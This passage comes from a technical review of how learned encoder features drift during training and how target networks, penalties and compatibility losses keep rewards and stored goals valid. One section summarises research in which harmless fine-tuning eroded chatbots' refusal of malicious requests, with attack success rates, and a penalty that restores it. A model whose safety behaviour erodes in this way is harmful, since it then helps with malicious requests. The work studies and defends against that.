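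Fu and colleagues propose a compromise that uses physical measurements instead of rewards. Their method compresses the output of a frozen image encoder into a smaller set of features. Some of these features must match the robot's own measurements, such as its joint positions, and the full set must retain enough information to reconstruct the encoder's output. Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the matched features recover the physical quantities up to an affine map, which can mix, rescale and shift them. A new linear head can therefore recover these quantities from the features, but a head from an earlier training run could still fail because a later run might produce a different affine map.

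### LeWorldModel and a goal stored earlier

Some jointly trained world models use no rewards at all. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train a small encoder and predictor from recorded images and actions. The two networks have about 15 million weights together, and the encoder describes each image with 192 numbers. Their loss has two terms:

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + 0.1 × SIGReg(Z)

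Unlike TD-MPC2, the first term has no stop-gradient, so the encoder could reduce it to zero by giving every image the same features. This failure is called collapse. The second term, in which Z is a batch of feature vectors, prevents it as follows:

1. Choose 1,024 random directions in the feature space.
2. Project all the feature vectors onto each direction, which gives one list of numbers per direction.
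3. Measure how far each list is from a standard bell curve, and average the results.

Features that follow a standard bell curve in every direction must also follow a multi-dimensional bell curve with the same spread in all directions. A collapsed encoder would fail this test badly. In training, the regularization term dropped quickly and then levelled off, while the prediction error fell steadily. Developers need to tune only one setting, a weight set here to 0.1, whereas an earlier method of the same kind had six.

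LeWorldModel planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, the system with a frozen DINOv2 encoder. It succeeded more often at block pushing and arm reaching, and slightly less often at moving a cube. It also did worse in the simplest environment, two connected rooms, perhaps because so few things vary there that 192 features can't easily form the required distribution.

This stability applies to the distribution of the features, not to the features of any particular image. The regularizer penalizes offsets and rescalings because they would change the average or the spread. But neither term of the loss prevents the features from being rotated or swapped, for the reasons given earlier about bell-curve features and prediction errors.

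The effect on a stored goal could be large. A typical LeWorldModel feature vector is about √192, or 13.9, long, and the vectors of two unrelated scenes are typically about 19.6 apart. If further training turned every feature vector by 30 degrees, a robot could reproduce its goal picture exactly and its new feature vector would still be 7.2 away from the stored one. At 90 degrees, the distance would be about 19.6, the same as for an unrelated scene.

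Maes and colleagues avoid the problem by encoding the goal picture with the same encoder as the current image and keeping all weights fixed during planning. Li, Li and colleagues did the same in *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) after training LeWorldModel for longer. Success rates barely changed, rising from 50.4% to 52.8% on a task with a wall and from 90.4% to 91.2% on block pushing. Planning therefore still works after further training when goals are encoded with the updated encoder, but these results would be the same even if the features had rotated and made every stored goal useless.

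Li and colleagues then continued training with two changes. The model learned to predict several steps ahead, and a new head learned to predict whether one state could be reached from another within a given number of steps. Unlike the step-count head described earlier, the new head distinguishes between going from A to B and going from B to A. Its gradients also updated the encoder. On the wall task, the success rate of planning by plain distance between features rose from 52.8% to 74.8%, and also using the new head during planning raised it to 83.6%.

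The gain with plain distance means that the extra training changed which scenes lie close together, and a rotation can't do that. Rotating a goal stored before this training therefore could not fully bring it up to date.

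## Slowly updated copies: target networks and momentum encoders

Many systems keep a copy of a network that follows the original after a delay. Unlike a frozen copy, it keeps changing, but more smoothly than the original. If this copy supplies the targets that the original learns to match, it is called a target network. A target network makes learning more stable, but it can't keep an objective fixed, because it eventually takes on every lasting change in the original.

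### A value estimate that chases itself

Researchers introduced target networks to solve a problem in learning values. In Q-learning, a standard method, the network's estimate for the current situation moves towards the target

y = r + γ max Q(x′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, γ is the weight on future rewards, and the last term is the network's own estimate for the best action a′ in the next situation x′. As *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, a training step that raises one estimate often raises the estimates for the next situation too. The target then rises as well, and the estimates can oscillate or grow without limit.

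This can happen with a single weight w. Suppose the cup robot estimates the value of a cup on the table as w and the value of a cup in the gripper as 2w. There are no rewards, so both values should be zero, but w starts at 1. If the robot trains only on the step from table to gripper, with γ = 0.99, the target is 1.98w, which is always higher than the estimate. If each update moves w a tenth of the way to the target, w reaches about 11,500 after 100 updates.

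If the target instead comes from a copy of the network saved at the start, it stays at 1.98 and w settles there. A new copy then raises the target to 3.92. With a new copy every 100 steps, w roughly doubles each time, so the estimate still diverges, but far more slowly. Real training data usually includes the later situations too, which can correct the estimate in the meantime. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the general point that target networks make the estimates change more steadily but don't change where they end up.

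*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) used a target network in DQN, an agent that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. DQN beat the best earlier methods on 43 of them. It also trained on randomly chosen past experience, and disabling either technique made it play worse.

### Periodic copies and running averages

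DQN copies all the network's weights every C steps and keeps the copy fixed in between. The other common form is a running average, which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, used for simulated physical tasks:

θ′ ← mθ′ + (1 − m)θ

Here θ stands for the network's weights and θ′ for the copy's, and m is a number slightly below 1. Papers often use τ instead, which means m in some and 1 − m in others. Without a target network, learning went very poorly in many of Lillicrap and colleagues' environments. The copy slowed the spread of new value estimates, but the added stability far outweighed this delay.

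After n steps, the copy's original weights make up a share mⁿ of its current weights. This share falls to one half when n = ln 2 / (−ln m).

The copy's lag behind a moving encoder follows the earlier formula for the lag of a jointly trained head, with 1 − m in place of η. If the encoder's weights move by v at every step, the gap settles at v/(1 − m), the distance the encoder covers in 1/(1 − m) steps.

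| m | Half-life of old weights, in steps | Delay behind a steadily moving encoder, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 10,000 |

*SiamJEPA* (2026) raises m through the last three values during training. A copy refreshed every C steps is between 0 and C steps old, so C = 200 gives the same average delay as m = 0.99.

A target network delays a change of meaning but doesn't prevent it, because once the gap between the copy and the encoder has settled, the copy moves as fast as the encoder. Suppose the cup robot's features turn by 0.001 radians per step, its fixed head (1, 0) reads an averaged copy with m = 0.99, and the encoder is linear, so that averaging its weights averages its features. After 524 steps the encoder has turned by 30 degrees. A head reading it directly would reward 0.87 of the height plus 0.5 of the redness,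 while the head on the copy rewards 0.91 of the height plus 0.41 of the redness. After 1,571 steps the encoder has turned by 90 degrees, and a head reading it would reward only redness. The head on the copy reaches that point 100 steps later. With m = 0.999 the delay is about 850 steps, which is less than the 1,000 in the table because the features move in a circle, not a straight line.

### Keeping stored vectors comparable

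He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, used a running average to keep stored vectors comparable with new ones. Their method, MoCo, takes two random crops of a photo. The encoder being trained processes one, and an averaged copy of it, the momentum encoder, processes the other. Training pulls the two resulting vectors together and pushes the first away from thousands of stored vectors of other photos. The stored vectors form a queue. Each step adds 256 new ones from the momentum encoder and removes the oldest.

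He and colleagues varied m while using a queue of 4,096 vectors (16 steps' worth), then measured how accurately a new linear classifier recognised images from the finished features.

| m | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | Training failed |
| 0.9 | 55.2 |
| 0.99 | 57.8 |
| 0.999 | 59.0 |
| 0.9999 | 58.9 |

Over 16 steps, a copy with m = 0.9 replaces 81% of its weights, while a copy with m = 0.999 replaces only 1.6%. With m = 0.999, all the vectors in the queue therefore come from nearly the same encoder. With m = 0 there is no averaging, so the queue mixes vectors from 16 successive versions of a fast-changing encoder. The training loss never settled at this setting.

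An older method, the memory bank, stores a vector for every training image and updates it only when that image comes up again, so some vectors are thousands of steps old. It reached 58.0% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for MoCo with an equally large set of comparison vectors. The two methods differ in other ways, so the test of m is cleaner evidence that stored vectors must come from similar encoders. Neither result shows that a head fitted early in training would still work at the end, because He and colleagues fitted a new classifier each time.

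### Networks that predict their own features

In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) dropped the comparison with other photos. Their network processes one distorted version of a photo and predicts the features that an averaged copy of itself computes for another version of the same photo. They tested several sources for the target features.

| Source of the target features | Accuracy (%) |
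|---|---|
| Random network, never updated | 18.8 |
| Running average, m starting at 0.999 | 69.8 |
| Running average, m starting at 0.99 | 72.5 |
| Running average, m starting at 0.9 | 68.4 |
| The current network itself | 0.3 |

The random network's features gave only 1.4% accuracy, so the network learned something even from a poor fixed target. A slowly moving target worked much better because each improvement in the network also improved its target. Grill and colleagues suspect that the averaged copy mainly keeps the predictor close to its best fit. They support this with a run that reached 66.5% without an averaged copy, using a higher learning rate for the predictor. Hauri and Zenke later used the same approach in their variant of DreamerV3.

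### Target networks in 2025 and 2026

Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) say in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* that target networks remain the standard choice for learning values. To measure the effect of the delay, they tracked DQN's weights between one periodic copy and the next on four simplified Atari games. In 97.8% of snapshots, the network in training was already closer to the next copy than the current copy was. Their method keeps the target network but trains on the examples where its targets agree best with the current network's. This gave a median gain of 38% in peak score on ten Atari games and increased running time by less than 4%.

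Some agents don't use a target network. *CrossQ* (2019) replaces it with careful normalization, which keeps the network's activations on a common scale. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) combines normalization with a penalty on large weights.

The evidence from image encoders is mixed. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) tested two self-predictive methods without averaging, and both lost accuracy and produced less varied features. The best model in *GURU* (2026) had an averaged target, but runs with averaged targets often collapsed. Training was more stable with SIGReg, the regularizer that LeWorldModel uses in place of averaging. SIGReg can also complement averaging. In *Drive vs. Decay* (2026), adding it to a method with an averaged target made the features more varied.

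A permanently frozen target can also beat an averaged one. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained one encoder to reconstruct hidden parts of videos, froze it, and trained a second encoder to predict its features. With the same videos and total number of training steps, this raised average accuracy over six benchmarks by 2.3% compared with the averaged-target method behind V-JEPA 2, the encoder in Assran and colleagues' robots. Grill and colleagues' fixed target therefore probably did badly because it was random rather than because it was fixed.

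A fixed target also makes the training loss easier to interpret. In one set of runs, the second encoder's loss predicted its later accuracy with an R² of 0.951. With a moving target, the loss can fall because the target has become easier to predict.

### Reusing vectors from earlier training steps

MoCo has to run a second encoder at every step. *Cross-Batch Memory for Embedding Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by storing vectors that the network being trained has already computed. The stored vectors give the network more examples to compare as it learns to find photos of the same product.

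Wang and colleagues measured drift as the squared distance between an image's features at step t and its features 10, 100 or 1,000 steps earlier. Over 10 steps, the drift was always small. Over longer intervals it was large at first, but the features became fairly stable within about 3,000 steps and moved extremely slowly once the learning rate fell. They call this "slow drift". They start the memory only after 1,000 warm-up steps, and they proved that a small error in a stored vector causes only a small error in the gradient. With the memory, the share of searches with a correct first result rose from 64.0% to 77.8% on one set of product photos.

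Slow drift still accumulates, as Ajanthan, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Cross Batch Normalization for Metric Learning*, pointed out. They correct every stored vector at each step, one feature at a time:

ẑ = σ_now × (z − μ_old) / σ_old + μ_now

Here μ_old and σ_old are the mean and standard deviation of a feature across the stored vectors, and μ_now and σ_now are the same statistics for the current batch of images. The table shows the percentage of searches whose first result is correct.

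| Method | Products | Clothes |
|---|---|---|
| No stored vectors | 75.9 | 88.8 |
| Stored vectors, uncorrected | 76.8 | 86.2 |
| Uncorrected, plus a loss on the current batch | 79.5 | 90.9 |
| Corrected | 80.6 | 91.5 |

For clothes, using uncorrected vectors was worse than using none, even though the oldest were only about 200 steps old. Adding a loss on the current batch, as Wang and colleagues' published code does, recovered most of the benefit.

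*Learning with Memory-based Virtual Classes for Deep Metric Learning* (Ko, Gu and Kim, 2021) uses representation drift as a training signal. The network learns to distinguish a class's current vectors from its vectors at an earlier step, for example 100 steps before. The task was harder when the old vectors were more recent, as would be expected if features move gradually.

Matching means and spreads corrects offsets and rescalings of individual features, but it can miss a rotation. If height and redness vary independently with the same mean and spread, the correction doesn't undo a swap of the two. If both means are also zero, it doesn't undo a 30-degree rotation either. It can even introduce an error by shifting the stored vectors when the encoder hasn't changed but the current batch happens to come from redder rooms.

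A stored vector is safe to reuse if the features move less during storage than the system can tolerate. If the cup robot's features turn by 0.001 radians per step, a goal embedding of length 1 is off by 0.1 after 100 steps and by 0.96 after 1,000. If the robot can tolerate an error of 0.1, it has to replace the vector within 100 steps. The limit may be much shorter early in training or after an increase in the learning rate, so developers need to measure the drift by re-encoding a sample of stored inputs. Wang and colleagues' memory can also tolerate more error per vector than the robot can, because each stale vector is one of thousands and soon leaves the queue. The robot's goal embedding is its entire objective and stays in use until someone replaces it.

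### Slow copies in rewards and goals

A reward head can read an averaged copy of the encoder, r(x) = w · φ′(x) + b, where φ′ is the copy. Averaging smooths out random fluctuations in the encoder. If these are independent from step to step, averaging with m = 0.99 reduces their standard deviation to 7% of its original value. When the encoder drifts steadily, the copy drifts at the same speed after an initial delay, so a head that keeps training on the copy's features lags behind them by v/η, just as it would lag behind the encoder's own features.

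For a goal, the current image and the goal picture have to go through the same copy:

r(x) = −‖φ′(x) − φ′(x_goal)‖

A periodic copy is convenient because the robot can encode the goal picture once after each update, and the stored vector stays exactly valid for the next C steps. With a running average, the vector starts to go out of date at the next step. If a world model learns to predict the averaged copy's features, its planner should also encode the goal with that copy, not with the encoder still being trained.

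A slow copy is useful over periods much shorter than its delay. With m = 0.999, the original weights still make up 90% of the copy after 105 steps. Keeping 90% for a million steps would require an m of about 0.9999999, which makes the copy practically frozen. The objective needs a permanent copy if its head has to keep working without new labels or refitting, if developers want to compare scores from the beginning and end of training, or if a goal is stored only as a vector, without its original image.

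An agent can use both kinds of copy. Its value estimates have to improve, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that learning cannot progress if their target never changes. The reward, by contrast, should keep its meaning. The cup robot could therefore train its value estimates towards

y = w · φ₀(x) + b + γ max Q′(x′, a′)

where φ₀ is a permanently frozen encoder that defines the reward, and Q′ is a target network that follows the robot's value estimates as they improve.

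## Regularizers that limit how features move

Developers can also let an encoder keep training but penalize it for moving. A regularizer is an extra term in the training loss that grows as the network departs from a reference, usually a saved copy of itself:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × penalty

With λ = 0 the encoder trains freely, and a very large λ practically freezes it. At values in between, the features still move, so an old head or stored goal isn't guaranteed to stay accurate, though it becomes less wrong than it would with λ = 0.

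### What each penalty holds fixed

In the table, θᵢ is one of the network's weights, p(x) is the set of probabilities the network outputs for input x, and a subscript 0 marks the saved copy.

| Penalty on | Formula | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Σ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² | Features that are very sensitive to small weight changes |
| Important weights | Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² | Features that depend on weights rated unimportant |
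| Features | Average of ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² | Features of inputs outside the chosen set |
| The objective's score | Average of (w · Δφ(x))² | The same, plus all movement at right angles to w |
| Outputs | Average of KL(p₀(x) ‖ p(x)) | Hidden features, if later layers compensate |

L2-SP, the plain weight penalty, needs no stored inputs. Unlike ordinary weight decay, it penalizes a rotation or a swap, because either one moves the weights away from their starting values. But how far the weights move is a poor guide to how far the features move. If one weight in a linear encoder changes by 0.01, the feature moves by 0.001 when that weight's input is 0.1, and by 1 when the input is 100.

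Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to each weight i in proportion to a factor Fᵢ, which estimates how strongly that weight affects the network's outputs on old data. Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of those outputs with respect to the weight. Weights that matter only to a separate reward head get a low Fᵢ unless the developers include that head's score among the outputs.

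Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, tested EWC on simulated robots whose body mass changed gradually. EWC worked better than methods that reset parts of the network to help it learn, as did keeping several copies of the weights, each pulled towards a faster and a slower neighbour. These results favour stability when the world changes slowly. They don't show how long an old reward head would have kept working, because in agents that had a reward head, it kept learning from new rewards.

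A feature penalty acts directly on the vectors that heads and goals use. Search engines use related losses to keep a new encoder compatible with stored vectors from an old one. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023) applied the squared-distance penalty to image models, after finding that models tended to forget more concepts when fine-tuning methods moved them far from their starting point. *Proxy-FDA* (2025) instead preserves the local structure of the feature distribution, on the grounds that squared distance may not capture what a model knows. This may be better for keeping general knowledge, but it is riskier for a fixed head, because a rotation of the features can change the head's output while leaving every input with the same neighbours.

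### Why an output penalty can miss drift

The divergence in the last row of the table is

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(y) log (p₀(y) / p(y))

summed over the possible outputs y. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually penalize the reverse, KL(p ‖ p₀), estimated on answers that the model in training writes. Both versions are zero when the old and new probabilities agree.

As the earlier algebra showed, the next layer can compensate for a change in the features and leave every output the same, so neither version penalizes the change. The cup robot could swap height and redness and adjust the layers that choose its actions without penalty, but its fixed reward head would then compute reward from redness instead of height.

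*Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) scores each possible direction of weight change, u, by how much it improves the task per unit of "behavioral drift", defined as √(uᵀFu). F is a full matrix, so it also covers the combined effect of changing two weights. In a network that computes v × b × x, with v and b both 1, raising b by 1% and lowering v by 1% leaves the output almost unchanged. The drift measure is therefore zero, even though the feature b × x has grown by 1%. EWC penalizes this change because it treats each weight separately.

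In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) also found that changes in outputs predicted forgetting better than changes in hidden features did. They trained small networks to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much the networks forgot about an earlier task, recognising clothes. Output divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the distance the hidden features moved explained only 52 to 55%. In larger language models, output divergence explained 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between output divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models and datasets.

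In these studies, forgetting means that the model's answers get worse, and an output penalty is a reasonable way to prevent that. The penalty does not protect a separate head that reads a hidden layer, although the features often stay stable, as they did in the models Tsatsos studied that had been trained only by reinforcement learning.

### Penalizing movement along the head

A head's score changes by w · Δφ(x), so the cheapest way to protect one head is to penalize only that quantity. Suppose the new task would move the features of some scene by u = (0.2, 0.6), and the cost of falling short is half the squared distance from u. A penalty of (λ/2)‖Δφ‖² shrinks the whole movement to

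Δφ = u / (1 + λ)

With the full penalty and λ = 9, the features move by (0.02, 0.06). If the penalty is instead (λ/2)(w · Δφ)² with w = (1, 0), only the first component shrinks, and the features move by (0.02, 0.6). The reward error is 0.02 either way, but the full penalty adds 0.162 to the new task's loss, while the narrow one adds 0.016. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the narrow penalty leaves 4,095 directions free. It also requires storing only one number per input instead of a vector.

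A goal embedding needs the full penalty because feature movement in any direction damages it. With several heads, each needs its own narrow penalty term, and these terms don't protect heads designed later.

*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied a penalty of this kind to chatbots. One direction r in a chatbot's features largely controls whether it refuses a request. This direction runs from the average features of harmless requests to the average for malicious ones. Fine-tuning on harmless reasoning problems and conversations rotated it, most sharply in the first pass through the data, and the models began to comply with malicious requests. Du and colleagues added the penalty |r · Δφ|, summed over every layer and every word-piece of the training answers. The table gives their results for LLaMA2.

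| Training | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Reasoning score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 41.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 | 66.0 |
| Mild penalty throughout | 28.8 | 66.2 |
| Strong penalty first, then none | 20.5 | 66.4 |
| 1,000 safety examples, no penalty | 35.3 | 66.8 |
| Safety examples, strong penalty first | 12.9 | 67.0 |

The mild setting was λ = 0.1 or 0.2. With λ at 1 or 2 throughout training, the models became even safer but gained less on the reasoning task, so Du and colleagues used the strong penalty only in the early phase. This lengthens training, and the right number of early passes differs between models. The mild penalty alone reduced the rate of successful attacks on LLaMA3 only from 71.3% to 62.7%.

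*Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) recommends the opposite schedule, in which the restraint starts weak and grows stronger. It argues that early in training the weights are still close to their starting values, and a strong restraint would stop the model from fitting the new task. Both recommendations may be right, because this method restrains the weights as a whole, which interferes with learning more than restraining a single direction does.

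### Subgoals in a space that keeps changing

In a hierarchical agent, a high-level policy sets subgoals and a low-level policy tries to reach them. The subgoal is often a point g in a learned feature space, and the low-level reward is −‖φ(s) − g‖, where φ maps the current state s into that space.

Every encoder update then disturbs both levels. Suppose the cup robot's high-level policy has learned to set the goal (0.9, 0.1), which means a raised cup in a grey room. After the two features swap, the low-level policy gets less reward for lifting the cup and more for finding something red. The same goal in the same situation now leads to a different outcome, but the high-level policy's stored experience still describes the old one. The high-level policy can relearn because its reward comes from the environment, but only as fast as the feature space stabilizes.

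Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, addressed this with a method called HESS. It trains the encoder with a loss from LESSON, an earlier method:

‖φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖ + max(0, δ − ‖φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₊c)‖)

The loss pulls successive states together and pushes states c steps apart to a distance of at least δ. It depends only on distances, so training can rotate or shift the whole space without raising it. HESS adds the penalty

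average of λ(s) × ‖φ(s) − φ_old(s)‖

where φ_old is the encoder just before the update. Before each update, HESS ranks its stored examples by their loss. The 30% with the lowest loss get λ(s) = 0.1, and the rest get zero.

The penalty restrains the features of states where they already fit well, usually in familiar parts of the environment. Newly discovered states have poorly fitted features, and holding those in place would preserve errors. The penalty also lets HESS train more often on the poorly fitted states without disturbing the others.

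Li and colleagues tested the parts of the method on simulated walking robots:

- Without the penalty, all the features kept moving. In a maze seen through images, the best subgoal from the starting point was upwards after 250,000 steps and to the right after 650,000. With it, features near the start hardly changed after the first 250,000.
- The penalty and the extra training on poorly fitted states helped most with image inputs. With direct measurements of position and speed, they made less difference.
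- Restraining too large a share of the states slowed the encoder's learning slightly.
- Setting λ(s) to either 0.1 or zero worked slightly better than varying it smoothly with the loss.
- Updating the encoder every 50 to 150 episodes worked, though 50 was slightly worse. At 500 the agent hardly learned the image maze at all.

HESS also chooses subgoals in rarely visited places that look reachable, and removing the reachability estimate greatly lowered success. HESS's advantage over LESSON therefore can't be attributed to stability alone.

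The reference φ_old moves at every update, so small changes accumulate. If each update rotated the space by half a degree, 60 updates would rotate it by 30 degrees. At the standard interval of 100 episodes, that would take 6,000 episodes. Policies that keep learning can adapt to such a slow rotation, but a subgoal stored at the beginning would be out of date. *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Latent Landmark Graphs* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reuses the penalty with the same kind of moving reference.

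### A probabilistic subgoal space

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning*, replaced the penalty with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar states have similar features. It treats the encoder's outputs F for a set of states as noisy measurements and estimates the features as

Z = C(C + σ²I)⁻¹F

where C contains the assumed covariance between each pair of states, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. Take two similar states with variance 1, covariance 0.9 and noise variance 1. If the encoder's output for one of them changes by 0.1, its estimated features move by only 0.037. If both outputs change by 0.1, they move by 0.066, and with many similar states almost the whole change comes through. The estimate therefore smooths out isolated jumps. It doesn't stop a drift that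 all states share, and rotating F simply rotates Z.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the final goal. The figures are percentages of successful trials.

| Task | LESSON | HESS | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, maze | 77 | 84 | 93 |
| Four-legged robot, crossing a chasm | 54 | 29 | 79 |
| Four-legged robot, four rooms seen through images | 21 | 42 | 57 |
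| Robot arm, pushing an object | 1 | 21 | 54 |

On the chasm task, HESS did worse than LESSON, which has no stability penalty. HESS finds unexplored places by counting visits to each region of the feature space, and Wang and colleagues think the counts misdirected its exploration because the space had changed since the visits were counted. They also used random starting points and targets in training, whereas Li and colleagues had kept both fixed. The evidence that the new features were more stable is a set of plots for the chasm task, which show that the features changed little after five million steps.

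Newer work mostly changes how agents choose subgoals. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Diffusional Subgoals* (2025) generates them with a diffusion model guided by a Gaussian process. *S3* (2026) favours subgoals whose rough outcome the agent can predict with confidence. It argues that the common practice of relabelling old experience so that the low-level policy appears not to change treats only the symptoms. A simpler option is to freeze the goal features. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) describes HIQL, an algorithm that learns these features while estimating values, freezes them, and then uses them to train both policies.

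### Reward models trained on weak labels

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied a feature penalty on reward models for chatbots in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. A small model learns from human judgements which of two answers is better, then labels new pairs to train a larger model. The larger model often did well on the dataset it was trained on but poorly on others.

The ANCHOR method keeps a frozen copy of the larger model during training and penalizes the squared distance between the two models' last-layer features, averaged over the features and the tokens of each answer. The table shows how often Llama models picked the better answer after training on HelpSteer3, one of three datasets of helpful answers.

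| Model | HelpSteer3 (%) | Anthropic Helpful (%) | UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that supplied the labels | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Large model, no penalty | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Feature penalty, λ = 10⁻² | 76.6 | 58.2 | 70.2 |
| Feature penalty, λ = 10⁻³ | 76.7 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| Feature penalty, λ = 10⁻⁴ | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Weight penalty, λ = 10⁻⁴ | 76.7 | 57.1 | 72.9 |

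With a penalty strength of 10⁻², the features stayed closest to the original model's, but the model adapted less well. At 10⁻⁴ they moved moderately, but less than with no penalty. Even the strongest penalty worked better than none on all three datasets. Since 10⁻⁴ was the weakest setting Le and colleagues tried, the best value may be lower.

Moving the unpenalized model's weights halfway back to their starting values was no substitute for the penalty, since it cut accuracy on HelpSteer3 to 56.8%, well below that of the model that had supplied the labels. Penalizing two middle layers instead of the last one gave lower accuracy in eight of nine comparisons. ANCHOR added about 14% to the training time in one typical run, and the finished model needs no extra computation to use.

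The penalty didn't fix every transfer. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% of its small teacher. A large Qwen model trained on human labels from HelpSteer3 reached only 58.4%, so part of the problem was probably that the two datasets reflect different preferences.

Le and colleagues also fitted new linear probes on the finished models' features. The probes scored 75.2% on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR and 71.1% without a penalty, so the features trained with ANCHOR had kept more information about which answers people prefer. The study didn't test whether an old reward head would stay valid, because it trained every head along with its features.

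### Choosing the inputs and the strength

A feature penalty limits how far features move on the inputs used to compute it, and on other inputs only as far as they share the same weights. In the earlier example of the robot that trained in daylight, daylight and lamplight images used separate parts of the input, so a penalty on daylight images would not limit how features move on lamplight images. The cup robot's developers should therefore compute the penalty on ordinary, rare and unfamiliar scenes. They can use far more scenes than in a labelled anchor set, because the old encoder supplies the reference values and nobody has to measure the cup's height. They must leave the anchor images out of the penalty, or the test will measure only how well the encoder has fitted them.

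The inputs also need to cover the whole range of the objective. The harmless fine-tuning data in Du and colleagues' experiment lay mostly on one side of the refusal direction, so they added safety examples. Similarly, a set of images with only low cups would leave the reward for high cups weakly protected. According to HESS, the penalty should also leave out inputs that the old encoder represents badly.

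Published regularization strengths don't carry over between systems. HESS used 0.1 and ANCHOR used 10⁻⁴, but these multiply losses on different scales. The formula for the shrunken movement gives a rough starting point. If training without the regularizer changes the cup robot's reward by 0.3 on average and the developers can accept 0.03, they need 1 + λ = 10, with λ measured relative to how sharply the new task's loss rises. They can then try values several factors of ten apart and keep the smallest that passes the acceptance test.

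| Setting | Old head on the anchor images | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty too weak | Large errors; a refitted head does much better | Learned well |
| Penalty too strong | Almost unchanged | Poor even on the training data |
| Wrong inputs | Good on scenes like those in the penalty, poor on others | Learned well |
| Penalty on outputs only | Can fail although the outputs match | Learned well |

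If no penalty strength passes both tests, the new task requires moving the features along w. The cup robot would have this problem if its new task required the encoder to measure height from the floor instead of the table. A stronger penalty would only block the task, so the developers would have to refit the head or give the objective its own frozen encoder.

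## Training a new encoder to stay compatible with the old one

Penalties on movement suit an encoder that keeps training from its existing weights. But developers sometimes replace an encoder, for example with a larger network that starts from random weights. They can train the new network so that its vectors work directly with those already stored, a property called backward compatibility.

Most research on this comes from image search. A search system stores a gallery, which holds the vectors its encoder has computed for millions or even billions of images. It encodes a user's query image and returns the gallery items with the closest vectors. If the operator installs a new encoder, the vectors of new queries no longer match those in the old gallery. The usual remedy is backfilling, or re-encoding every stored image. This is slow and expensive, and some photo programs disable search until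 it is finished. Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2021) point out in *CoReS* that backfilling can also be impossible, when privacy concerns have kept the operator from storing the images. A robot's stored goal corresponds to a gallery item, and its current camera image corresponds to a query.

### What counts as compatible

Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, gave the problem its standard definition. The strict version covers every pair of images. If two images show the same person, the new vector of one must be at least as close to the old vector of the other as the two old vectors were. If they show different people, it must be at least as far away. Checking every pair in a large gallery is impractical, so Shen and colleagues test overall accuracy instead:

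M(new, old) > M(old, old)

M is the accuracy on a fixed set of searches. The first encoder in the brackets processes the queries, and the second processed the gallery. If the old system identifies the right person in 59% of searches, the new encoder has to exceed 59% on the gallery that the old encoder processed. Keeping the old encoder would give exactly 59%, so it doesn't pass.

Passing this test is a weaker guarantee for a robot than for a search engine. If a new encoder corrects 12 of every 100 searches and breaks one that used to work, the search engine is clearly better off. But if a robot has a single stored goal, that goal might be the one that breaks.

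### The influence loss

Shen and colleagues' encoders learn by classification. A classifier on top of the encoder has one weight vector for each person in the training set, and training moves the features of a photo towards the weight vector of the right person. Their method, backward-compatible training, reuses this classifier:

1. The developers save the old encoder's classifier and freeze it.
2. They train the new encoder with a new classifier, usually on more data.
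3. They add a second term to the loss, which measures how badly the old classifier does when it reads the new encoder's features.
4. After training, they discard both classifiers and use the new encoder for queries.

The total loss is

L(new classifier, new encoder) + λ L(old classifier, new encoder)

The second term is called the influence loss. When it is low, a person's new features lie near the old classifier's weight vector for that person, as the person's old features do.

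The old classifier has no weight vectors for people newly added to the training set. Shen and colleagues tried two solutions. One runs the new people's photos through the old encoder and uses each person's average features as the missing weight vector. The other trains the new encoder to produce features from which the old classifier computes the same probabilities as it did from the old features.

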